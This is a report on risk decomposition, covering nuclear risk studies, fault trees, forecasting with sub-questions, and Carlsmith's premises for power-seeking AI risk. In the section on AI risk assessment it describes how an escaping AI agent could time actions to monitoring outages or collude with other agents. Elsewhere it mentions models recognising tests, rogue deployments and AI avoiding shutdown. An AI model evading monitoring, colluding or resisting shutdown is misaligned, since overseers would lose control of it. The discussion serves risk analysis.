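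A stricter test would use only the American water-cooled power reactors that the study covered. Of the accidents named above, only Three Mile Island happened at one of these. One observed accident is statistically compatible with an expected number from about 0.03 to 5.6, so this comparison can't show whether the study's estimate was good.

Analysts can get more information from near misses, or precursors. They estimate the chance that each one would have led to core damage, then add up these chances and divide by the reactor-years to get a rate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* reports that the NRC screened 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 52 significant events, with Three Mile Island counted as a 100% chance of core damage. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, applied this approach mainly to Western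 reactors. They found a large improvement since Three Mile Island and a recent core damage rate similar to those in risk assessments.

This is the best evidence that modern assessments are roughly right, but it isn't fully independent of them. Wheatley and colleagues used elements of risk assessment in their calculation, so some errors could affect both figures.

### Branches that nobody misses

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), tested whether readers notice when an analyst leaves out a route. They used a tree of reasons why a car won't start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". People estimated how often each branch would be the cause.

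Students who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" about 8%. Other students saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. They should have given "all other problems" about 47% to cover the missing causes, but they gave it 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to make up for the missing branches. People thought a branch was more important when the researchers split it in two, as support theory would predict.

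Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations. People may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree made it complete. Such trust would be a particular problem for a professional risk assessment, because readers have more reason to trust an expert's tree than one in a psychology experiment.

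### Applying the method to AI

The study gave rise to a method that engineers call probabilistic risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns this method into a workbook for AI developers, evaluators and regulators.

The main difficulty is that an AI model has no equivalent of a reactor's pumps and valves. Engineers can't easily divide a neural network into parts with separate functions, let alone look up how often each part fails. Assessors using the workbook instead start from the model's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and what it can do in its environment, then trace how each could lead to harm. Working through a standard list should help them notice missing branches if the list is reasonably complete.

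Without failure records, assessors can't justify precise probabilities either. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, much as Lewis and colleagues recommended limits instead of single numbers where data was scarce. The bands widen quickly when the probabilities of several steps are multiplied. If three steps are required and each has a conditional probability between 1% and 10%, the overall probability is between one in a million and one in a thousand. That range may accurately reflect what assessors know, but it could be too wide for a developer to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

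A reactor also doesn't pursue goals. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing a modern AI model to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running, and warn that a model may find and exploit ways to fail that nobody has listed. The closest equivalent at a nuclear plant is sabotage, which Rasmussen's team left out of its calculations.

Deliberate action can make the ordinary failure rates almost irrelevant. In the power-loss sequence, a storm that brings down the grid would disable the backup pumps only by chance, but a saboteur might disable them before cutting the power. The probability of a melt would then depend on whether he could do both, rather than on how often each happens by accident.

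An AI agent trying to escape could similarly wait until its monitoring was down, or work with other agents that share its flaws. If monitoring is down 1% of the time, an agent that acts at a random time has a 1% chance of escaping notice because of an outage. An agent that can detect outages and wait for one has a chance close to 100%.

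## Sub-questions in forecasting by people and AI systems

Engineers can check the reactor study's estimate against only a handful of core melts. Forecasters of elections, court rulings and prices learn hundreds of outcomes a year, so researchers can measure whether splitting a question into sub-questions makes forecasts more accurate. Many recent tests use AI forecasters, partly because an AI model can answer the same question with and without sub-questions, and its first answer doesn't affect its second.

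### Tetlock's advice

In *Superforecasting*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner advise forecasters to break a problem into its knowable and unknowable parts. For example, a forecaster asked whether a parliament will pass a bill by December can look up how many sitting days remain and how often bills at this stage have passed. She has to guess whether the governing coalition will hold together, but if she writes that guess down, a colleague can challenge it.

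The best-known experiments on human forecasters don't show how much splitting a question into sub-questions helps, because they tested it together with other techniques. Tetlock and his colleagues gave randomly chosen volunteers in a geopolitical forecasting tournament a short training in probabilistic reasoning. It covered several techniques, including splitting questions and starting from a base rate (how often similar events have happened), and the trained volunteers made more accurate forecasts.

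### Giving an AI forecaster sub-questions

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested the use of sub-questions more directly. They drew 500 questions at random from the 1,499 that their agents had generated, and an agent wrote three to five sub-questions for each. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions. Gemini 3 Pro then forecast the main question using the sub-questions, GPT-5's research and forecasts, and the original research. In the comparison condition, Gemini 3 Pro had only the original research.

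Adding sub-questions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. This was a bit more than half the improvement from replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro as the final forecaster, which was 0.015 on the full set of questions. When the researchers resampled their 500 questions 10,000 times, the version with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of the samples. They call the improvement significant, though it falls just short of the usual 95% threshold even on a one-sided test.

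The agents also did extra research for the sub-questions, two days after their research on the main questions. Bosse and colleagues didn't include a condition in which agents did the same amount of extra research, equally recent, without sub-questions. The gain could therefore have come from reading more or from reading later news.

The experiment also didn't test multiplication, because Gemini 3 Pro was told to use the sub-forecasts if it found them helpful and not to anchor on them too much. The agents that forecast the sub-questions didn't know the main question, so they couldn't choose answers to suit a conclusion, as some of the CIA's analysts had done.

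The gain seems to have come from better calibration. Bosse and colleagues divide the Brier score into a calibration error, a term for how well the forecasts separate events that happened from events that didn't, and a constant that depends only on how often the events happened. With sub-questions, the calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but the separation got slightly worse, from 0.091 to 0.083. The model had become less biased without getting better at telling which events would happen. Every model in the study gave forecasts that were too high on average, between 37% and 42% when only 29% of the events happened, so lowering every forecast might have captured part of the gain. But these components are noisy in a sample of 500. On the full set, the same model had a calibration error of only 0.013 without sub-questions.

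### Telling a model to split the question

If splitting a question is itself what improves forecasts, instructing a model to split it might be enough. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, using 38 prompts, 100 questions and four models from 2024. One prompt was a plain request for a probability, and each of the other 37 added or changed an instruction. With the "Fermi estimate" prompt, the model had to identify the main components of the outcome, estimate each one and combine them. With the "time decomposition" prompt, it had to give a probability for each period before the deadline.

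Here are the results for six of the prompts. A negative change is an improvement.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | – | 13.4 |
| Start from a base rate | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Time decomposition | −0.008 | 16.2 |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 | 16.7 |
| Fermi estimate | +0.008 | 17.2 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |

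Only the change for Bayesian reasoning was statistically significant. In a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and between models, the improvement from starting with a base rate was also significant. The three decomposition prompts had no significant effect in either analysis. The published figures imply a 95% interval for event decomposition from an improvement of about 0.004 to a loss of about 0.018. A gain as large as the one in Bosse and colleagues' experiment therefore looks unlikely for these models and this prompt.

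The Bayesian prompt told the models to start with a prior probability and update it for each new piece of information. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the reasoning. The prompt also produced the most extreme forecasts of any prompt, as Edwards's computer had when it multiplied likelihood ratios. Extreme forecasts tend to worsen the scores of a forecaster who knows little, and these models averaged Brier scores between 0.21 and 0.23, not much better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. But extreme forecasts can't be the whole explanation for poor scores, because a prompt to reason step by step moved forecasts as far from 50% as the Fermi prompt did and still scored slightly better than the plain question.

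In their second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues added two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tried a prompt written by superforecasters. It told the model to think of two or three related statements, give new odds for the main outcome if each statement were true, and then settle on a final probability. This made forecasts less accurate, raising the Brier score by 0.023, the only significant effect among the 18 prompts in that experiment. The prompt didn't require the model to estimate how likely the related statements were, which a forecaster needs to know to average over the cases where a statement is true and where it's false. A model that skips this step may give too much weight to events it has just come up with.

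The models in both experiments are now old, and they had no research to use beyond what they had learned in training. Reasoning models also tend to break a problem into steps before answering, even when not told to. Their forecasts "without decomposition" therefore aren't really holistic estimates, and explicitly telling them to decompose the question may add little.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tests a method for making an AI forecaster's answers to related questions more consistent. For example, the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't should add up to 100%. Across 1,587 questions, the method cut the squared error on this check by almost 90%, and the Brier score on the original questions fell from 0.152 to about 0.138. On reversed versions of the questions, which asked whether the event would *not* happen, the Brier score fell by 20%.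 A perfectly consistent forecaster would score the same on both versions, so the original forecaster must have been noticeably worse on the reversed ones.

This agrees with the gain from correcting intelligence analysts' probability estimates for coherence. An assessor using a chain of sub-questions could apply the same check by also asking a model for the probability that the outcome won't happen.

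### Measuring what an answer is worth

All these tests used sub-questions to improve a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute has worked more on which sub-questions are worth asking. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method behind the study of 75 questions in this report's first section. In an interview of about an hour, each expert first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The expert then named an event, at least 10% likely by a date such as 2030, that would change this estimate a lot, and gave the new estimate. Assuming this event had happened, the expert named another for a later date, and then usually a third. A separate team turned the events into questions with exact criteria, because a phrase like "major progress" is too vague to settle later.

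A conditional tree looks like the chains in earlier sections, but its events only have to be informative about extinction risk. They don't have to be necessary for extinction or cause it. Nobody multiplies probabilities along the tree to get the risk, so leaving out a route makes the tree less useful but doesn't make the estimate too low.

To score a question, the researchers use its value of information, which measures how much its answer would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty on average. They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. It is 0 when the forecaster is certain and 1 when her probability is 50%:

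H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

If U is the main outcome and C is the event in the sub-question, then:

value of information = H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U given C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U given not C))

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10%, which is an uncertainty of 0.469 bits. She thinks there is a 30% chance that evaluators will catch a model copying itself to outside servers by 2030. If they do, she would raise her estimate to 24%, and if not, she would lower it to 4%. These numbers fit together, because 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%. The value of information is:

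0.469 − 0.3 × 0.795 − 0.7 × 0.242 ≈ 0.061 bits

That is 13% of her original uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues report this percentage because a forecaster who starts near 0% or 100% has little uncertainty to remove, so her raw scores would always look small.

A dramatic but very unlikely event scores close to zero, as in the first section's example. The interviewers found that experts still tended to propose such events. They also admit they should have asked each expert for the probability of her events, which was also missing from the superforecasters' prompt.

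The scores for real questions were low. The most informative question asked whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. Its answer would remove 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The second most informative, about AI systems stripping many people of rights or assets, scored 3.6%, and a question about revenue from deep learning scored 1.7%. The best of the popular questions from forecasting platforms scored 0.28%. Nine of the 13 interview questions in this comparison beat all ten platform questions, but this was not a hard test because the platforms weren't trying to find good indicators of extinction.

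Some of the conditional forecasts were also made in under a minute, though they concerned events decades away. The interviewed experts were not a representative group either, since 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%. The institute has posted the extinction question on the platform Metaculus, with four of its most informative indicators and a pair of conditional questions for each, so forecasters there can now add their own estimates.

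### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

If sub-questions can show why people disagree, they should work well when both sides have plenty of time and are trying to understand each other. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

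At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said their changes were unrelated to the arguments they had heard. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone did not explain the gap.

The participants looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system had dangerous capabilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would change their views. The concerned group would be less worried if years passed without such a demonstration. But the institute expected one of the top cruxes to close only about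 5% of the gap between the median pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

An invented example shows why an informative question may do so little to bring people together. A concerned expert puts the risk at 20%. She thinks a dangerous finding is 50% likely, and would move to 25% if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%. He thinks the finding is 20% likely, and would move to 0.4% or 0.025%. A dangerous finding would quadruple his estimate, but it would also widen the gap between them from 19.9 points to 24.6. Without a finding, the gap would shrink to 15.0. If they compromise on a one in three chance of a finding, the expected gap is 18.2 points, which is only about 9% smaller than before. (The institute's own measure of disagreement is based on entropy, as with the value of information, but the idea is the same.)

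Resolving several such cruxes would not necessarily close several times as much of the gap as resolving one. If evaluators find one dangerous capability, they will probably find others too, and the institute didn't ask how the answers were related. It found that commonly debated topics, such as the near-term economic effects of AI, made weak cruxes.

Most of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic didn't expect this until 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would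 respond. Their estimates for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

The institute reports that the concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were useful for forecasting. A reader of its summary objected that this omits the concerned group's own description of its view, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The two sides may therefore have disagreed about whether catastrophe or survival requires many steps. If catastrophe requires ten steps with a 50% chance each, its probability is about 0.1%, but if survival requires ten steps with a 95% chance each, the probability of catastrophe is about 40%. A forecast about any single step would not settle which description is right.

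*All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, an online essay, makes the related criticism that asking both sides for conditional forecasts on the same list of events may miss why they disagree. People often disagree because they think about the world in different terms. It can help to put your own probabilities into the other person's decomposition, as described in the first section. If the result is close to your holistic estimate, you probably disagree about the numbers. If it's far off, one of you may have structured the question wrongly.

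### Can language models find good sub-questions?

Interviewing 24 people and writing 75 questions takes a lot of work, so it would help if a language model could do it. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each model read up to ten news articles and proposed one sub-question that should resolve within a 30-day period. Another model worked out when and how the sub-question resolved. The researchers then compared the average market price in the 24 hours before and after the resolution, and scored the change in bits.

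The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, equivalent to a market moving from 50% to about 57%. Prices are always shifting a little, so picking a moment at random would have scored 0.007 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to 55%. Picking the moment with the largest price change in hindsight would have scored 0.129 bits. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing, and the researchers didn't correct for having run eight tests. Scores were closely correlated with general capability, so newer models would probably do better.

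Small differences in wording mattered a lot. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, traders in one market bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude's sub-question was whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the sub-question from DeepSeek's model was whether they would both arrest and charge one. The police arrested two suspects on 25 October, and the market moved by 0.135 bits. When charges followed four days later, it moved by only 0.002 bits, because traders already knew most of what mattered. An assessor who chooses a late or overly strict indicator of AI risk could miss the useful warning in the same way.

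Dai and colleagues also gave three other models one of Claude's sub-questions and its answer. This improved their average Brier score on the main questions from 0.198 to 0.176. Real forecasters wouldn't have the answer yet, and a forecast of it would help less. In a risk assessment, the equivalent of having the answer is running the test instead of guessing its result.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (October 2026) tests whether a model can predict its cruxes, the factual questions on which its own forecasts will disagree. In the main experiment, a small OpenAI model read scouting reports on the two teams in a basketball game and predicted the cruxes. It then made nine separate forecasts of the game from the same reports and identified the actual cruxes between each pair of forecasts. The researchers pooled 25 predicted and 25 actual cruxes, grouped those with the same meaning, and counted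 the groups that contained both kinds.

Across 59 games, an average of 13.4% of the groups contained both kinds, compared with the 39.2% expected if the two lists had been random samples from the same pool. For 15 questions from Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. The result shows that the two lists differed systematically, and the researchers found the same pattern with three other families of models. The paper describes this as doing worse than a random shuffle, but that does not mean the model would have done better by guessing, because the shuffle mixes the actual cruxes into both lists and a guessing model could not do that.

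Some of the mismatch probably comes from what counts as a crux. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive. One of the actual cruxes was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a game ten days earlier. Anyone could look that up, and a person listing the main uncertainties would have no reason to mention it. When the researchers asked for predictions as specific as the actual cruxes, the gap narrowed by about a third. They also counted every crux equally, so most of the cruxes the model missed may have been questions that would hardly have changed its forecast.

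Identifying the cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better than predicting them (18.8% of groups were shared, compared with 25.1% for a random shuffle), but it still missed many of the actual cruxes. A team assessing an AI model therefore has reason to have several people or AI systems fill in the chain separately and then compare their rows, instead of agreeing beforehand on where they expect to differ.

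## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of existential risk from AI

The best-known chain of premises about AI risk comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put probabilities on six premises which together imply that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. More than 30 other people have since given their own probabilities for some or all of these premises. We can use their answers to see where they disagree and to check some of the criticisms of multiplying the probabilities together.

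### The six premises

The argument concerns "advanced agents", the table's term for AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand, with reasonable accuracy, what they could do by gaining power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

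| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced agents | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised systems that don't plan may do the work as well |
| 3. Agents that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Ordinary testing may expose most of the problems |
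| 4. Some deployed agents seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller incidents may prompt people to act first |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may regain control after the first disasters |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems may create a good future anyway |

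An existential catastrophe here means, roughly, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The product is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith rounds this to 5% and asks readers to treat the figure as tentative. When he put low and high values into every row, the answer ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also had general doubts, because detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it.

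In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note doesn't say which premises had changed.

### Which premises the evidence bears on

By late 2026, companies are selling AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks on computers. This is strong evidence for the second premise and for much of the first. If an assessor sets both to 100% and changes nothing else, the product is:

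0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

The risk nearly doubles, to about 10%, before she has reconsidered any of the later premises.

People still argue about the second premise because "strong incentives" has no exact meaning. In one online discussion, a critic of the 80% figure argued that spending of more than $1 billion a year had already settled the question. Another participant kept an estimate near 90%, reasoning that some other design might be more useful by the time anyone could build agents that fully met the definition.

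Leaving the third premise at 40% is hard to justify if the first has come true early. One of Carlsmith's reasons for not going higher was that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for. He also expected default forms of testing to reveal many problems before deployment. But some models now recognise tests, as the first section described, so testing may reveal less than he hoped. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps its claims onto his premises, lists this kind of awareness as a precondition for the danger. Such awareness makes the third premise more likely, but it is far from enough to show that safe agents are much harder to build.

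METR's finding that agents inside four AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments bears on the third and fourth premises, as do the agent incidents of July 2026, which a later section covers. The incidents caused far less than $1 trillion of damage, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He expected a good number of smaller incidents to come first, so the small scale of those in July isn't strong evidence against his estimate.

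For the fifth premise, people mostly argue from other disasters. Nate Soares, who reviewed the report, notes that Covid-19 cost about $10 trillion and argues that it did not lead governments to stop risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but suggested also looking at the reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. The sixth premise is largely a question of ethics, and no test of an AI model can settle it.

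### The invited reviewers

Twelve people reviewed the report at Open Philanthropy's invitation, among them philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. These are the answers of six reviewers, in percent:

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
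| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

The chain of premises makes it easy to see where two people disagree. Carlsmith's total is more than 200,000 times Thorstad's, although Thorstad is more confident about the first and last premises. Most of the gap comes from the probabilities Thorstad gives the third premise (0.1%) and the fifth (0.5%). If he had given each of them 40%, as Carlsmith did, his total would be 0.7%.

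The estimate of more than 77% came from Soares. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he used a shorter, three-premise version of the argument from the report's appendix. He gave 85% to advanced agents being built, 95% to aligned agents being harder to build than misaligned ones, and 95% to catastrophe following from that. These multiply to 77%, which he thought was a bit low. He doubted that there would be many warnings in the form of AI failures that cause a trillion dollars of damage, because he expected AI systems to pass quickly from being too weak to cause that much damage to being able to kill everyone.

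Rohin Shah, who summarised the report for the Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities to the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's. His overall estimate was 3%, which he raised to about 4% after deciding he had set the fourth premise too low.

### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also paid $231,000 for a review by superforecasters from Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's forecasting tournament. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered the questions separately. They then discussed them as a team, more superforecasters joined, and everyone could update their forecasts until May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports the results. All figures in the table are percentages, and the superforecasters' figures are medians.

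| Source | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Superforecasters, September 2022 | 67.5 | 85 | 50 | 30 | 13.5 | 76.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the last three far lower ones. Their May 2023 medians imply a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage, but only a 0.5% chance that humanity loses power.

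The forecasters' overall estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their median answers to the premises, as one would expect if multiplying made the answer too low. But in the first round, the product was three times the overall estimate. Multiplying medians can mislead in either direction because the median answers to different premises usually come from different people. If most forecasters give a very low probability for one premise, but the premise differs between them, every median can be moderate even though most forecasters' own answers multiply to a tiny number.

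It is better to compare each person's overall estimate with the product of that person's own answers. In the first round, 12 of the 21 gave an overall figure that closely matched their product, so they had probably just multiplied. Four gave a higher figure, one gave a lower one, and the other four's answers don't allow a clean comparison. Two of the higher figures were far above the product, at 5% against 0.007% and 15% against 0.4%. But both were identical to the forecaster's answer on the fifth premise, so these two forecasters may have misunderstood the last question. The exercise therefore provides very few holistic estimates to compare with the multiplied ones.

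The superforecasters also put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 at 40%. Assuming it arrives by then, they gave a 6% chance that humanity would lose control of it by 2200, resulting in extinction or a drastically reduced future. Together, these estimates imply a risk of at least 2.4%. This is higher than the 1% from the main question, but it covers another 130 years and uses a different definition of the technology.

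Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters' estimates. He had already expected many thoughtful people to give lower numbers than his. The superforecasters' written arguments did not persuade him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He was especially reluctant to defer to them on the sixth premise. If they had given it 95%, as he did, multiplying their six probabilities would have produced 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

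### Silver's forecast and the multiple-stage fallacy

Soares and Kokotajlo both suspected that the form of the argument lowered the estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this suspected error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast about Donald Trump.

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave each one a 50% chance, for a combined chance of about 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote about this estimate, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

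Yudkowsky makes three separate criticisms of forecasts like this:

- People fail to condition. They judge a late stage using their present picture of the world, when they should imagine how surprised they would be if every earlier stage had already happened.
- They avoid extreme probabilities. Giving 90% to one stage and then 80% to the next feels overconfident, so enough stages will make anything look unlikely.
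- They treat optional stages as required, when there are other ways to reach the outcome.

He thinks the first criticism applies to Silver and that the third was not critical. An example with invented numbers can show how much the first might matter. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was an unusually strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that he was an ordinary one, with a 40% chance of passing each stage. Trump's average chance at each stage is then 50%, as in Silver's forecast. But his chance of passing all six stages is 11%, and once he has passed four, his chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to the market's figure.

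Silver gave a different explanation. He said the main problem was that the forecast did not come from a statistical model, according to Morris (2016) in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*. He had turned "subjective odds" into percentages because the modern nomination process only dates from 1972 and the data is patchy. He also considered his early forecasts overconfident, but noted that it is hard to judge a probabilistic forecast from one event, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. Events with a true probability of 2% do happen one time in 50. The forecast clearly illustrates the fallacy, but it can't show how often people commit it.

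### Did Carlsmith avoid extreme probabilities?

Soares argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will end up with a probability near 1 in 2^n for n steps, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He found it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%.

Carlsmith's appendix has a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This is slightly lower than his answer from six premises, though it should be at least as high because the shorter version drops the requirement for strong incentives. If the explanation above were complete, using fewer premises should have raised the answer. The comparison is only weak evidence, because Carlsmith deliberately kept the versions consistent and admits that he was used to thinking in terms of six premises.

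Soares tried the same comparison on himself. He got 77% with three premises, then quickly estimated all six at 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which gave 69%. His answer fell when he used more premises, even though he was trying to avoid this. The drop was only 8 percentage points, and he had rounded the probability of each premise to the nearest 5%.

Several people who estimated the six premises were willing to give very low probabilities. Thorstad gave 0.1% to the third premise, and one superforecaster gave 0.001% to the fourth. A single answer that low keeps the total at or below that figure, whatever the other five are. High answers have much less effect. To reach a total of 50% with the same probability for each premise, an assessor has to give each one 89%, while Carlsmith's answers are equivalent to about 61% each. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether he was reluctant to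 go higher or really doubted each premise that much.

### Did the reviewers fail to condition?

An online analysis of the invited reviewers' answers found positive correlations across reviewers for 13 of the 15 possible pairs of the six premises. A reviewer who gave one premise a high probability therefore tended to give the others high probabilities too.

The analyst warned readers to put almost no trust in this result, because it came from only about a dozen people and the 15 correlations overlap. Soares had also given combined answers for some of the premises, which the analyst divided into equal parts. This gave Soares answers above 97% on five premises, which pushes the correlations up.

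Even a solid correlation of this kind would not show that reviewers had failed to condition on the earlier premises, because general pessimism would explain it just as well as dependence between the premises. A reviewer who thinks civilisation handles new dangers badly will give higher probabilities to several premises than one who thinks it handles them well, even if both condition perfectly. It would be better to ask each reviewer about a later premise twice, once assuming that the earlier ones are true and once without that assumption. The published answers include only the conditional version.

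The correlations matter to someone who is unsure which reviewer to believe. Nine reviewers answered all six premises. If you average their answers to each premise and multiply the six averages, you get 5.6%. If you multiply each reviewer's answers and then average the nine products, you get 11.2%. The second method is right for someone who thinks each reviewer is equally likely to be correct, because it keeps each reviewer's six answers together. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for nearly three-quarters of the 11.2%, so the figure depends heavily on who the reviewers were.

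In his replies to the review, Carlsmith wrote that he had been thinking of revising the fifth premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where humanity loses power might be more closely linked than he had assumed. Raising that premise from 40% to 60% would have made his total 7.7%. He was less convinced that the other premises were linked, because how hard it is to align AI seems to have little to do with when advanced AI arrives or how competently society responds. The main link he could see was that if pessimists like Yudkowsky turn out to be right about some of these things, they are more likely to be right about the rest.

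This is also a reason not to stop at 10% after setting the first two premises to 100%. Soares argues that when the first steps of a prediction come true, the person who made it probably understood something, so the later steps deserve more confidence too. How much more depends on how surprising the early steps were. Many people who reject the later premises also expected powerful AI agents, so the arrival of such agents is only weak evidence for either side.

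### Are all six premises required?

Carlsmith acknowledges that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false, and calls his estimate a lower bound. Someone might build advanced agents out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

Almost any scenario in which AI takes over includes enormous damage and a loss of human power, so the last three premises are hard to avoid. The second and third are the premises a scenario could most likely do without. Carlsmith doubted that scenarios outside the chain made up close to half of the risk. If they made up half, his total would have been about 10%. Lifland put the risk at 30% within the chain and at 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. The larger estimate also covers routes that Carlsmith was not trying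 to estimate, such as people misusing AI.

For this chain, optional steps are probably the least serious of Yudkowsky's three criticisms. Carlsmith reckons they could make the estimate too low by a factor of 2 at most, whereas setting all six probabilities to 90% would multiply it by 10.

### The case for multiplying

The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so any mistake must be in the numbers or the choice of steps. One online commenter joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the equation is false. Another writer thinks the method gives answers that are systematically too low, but conceded that he had not seen good evidence of this.

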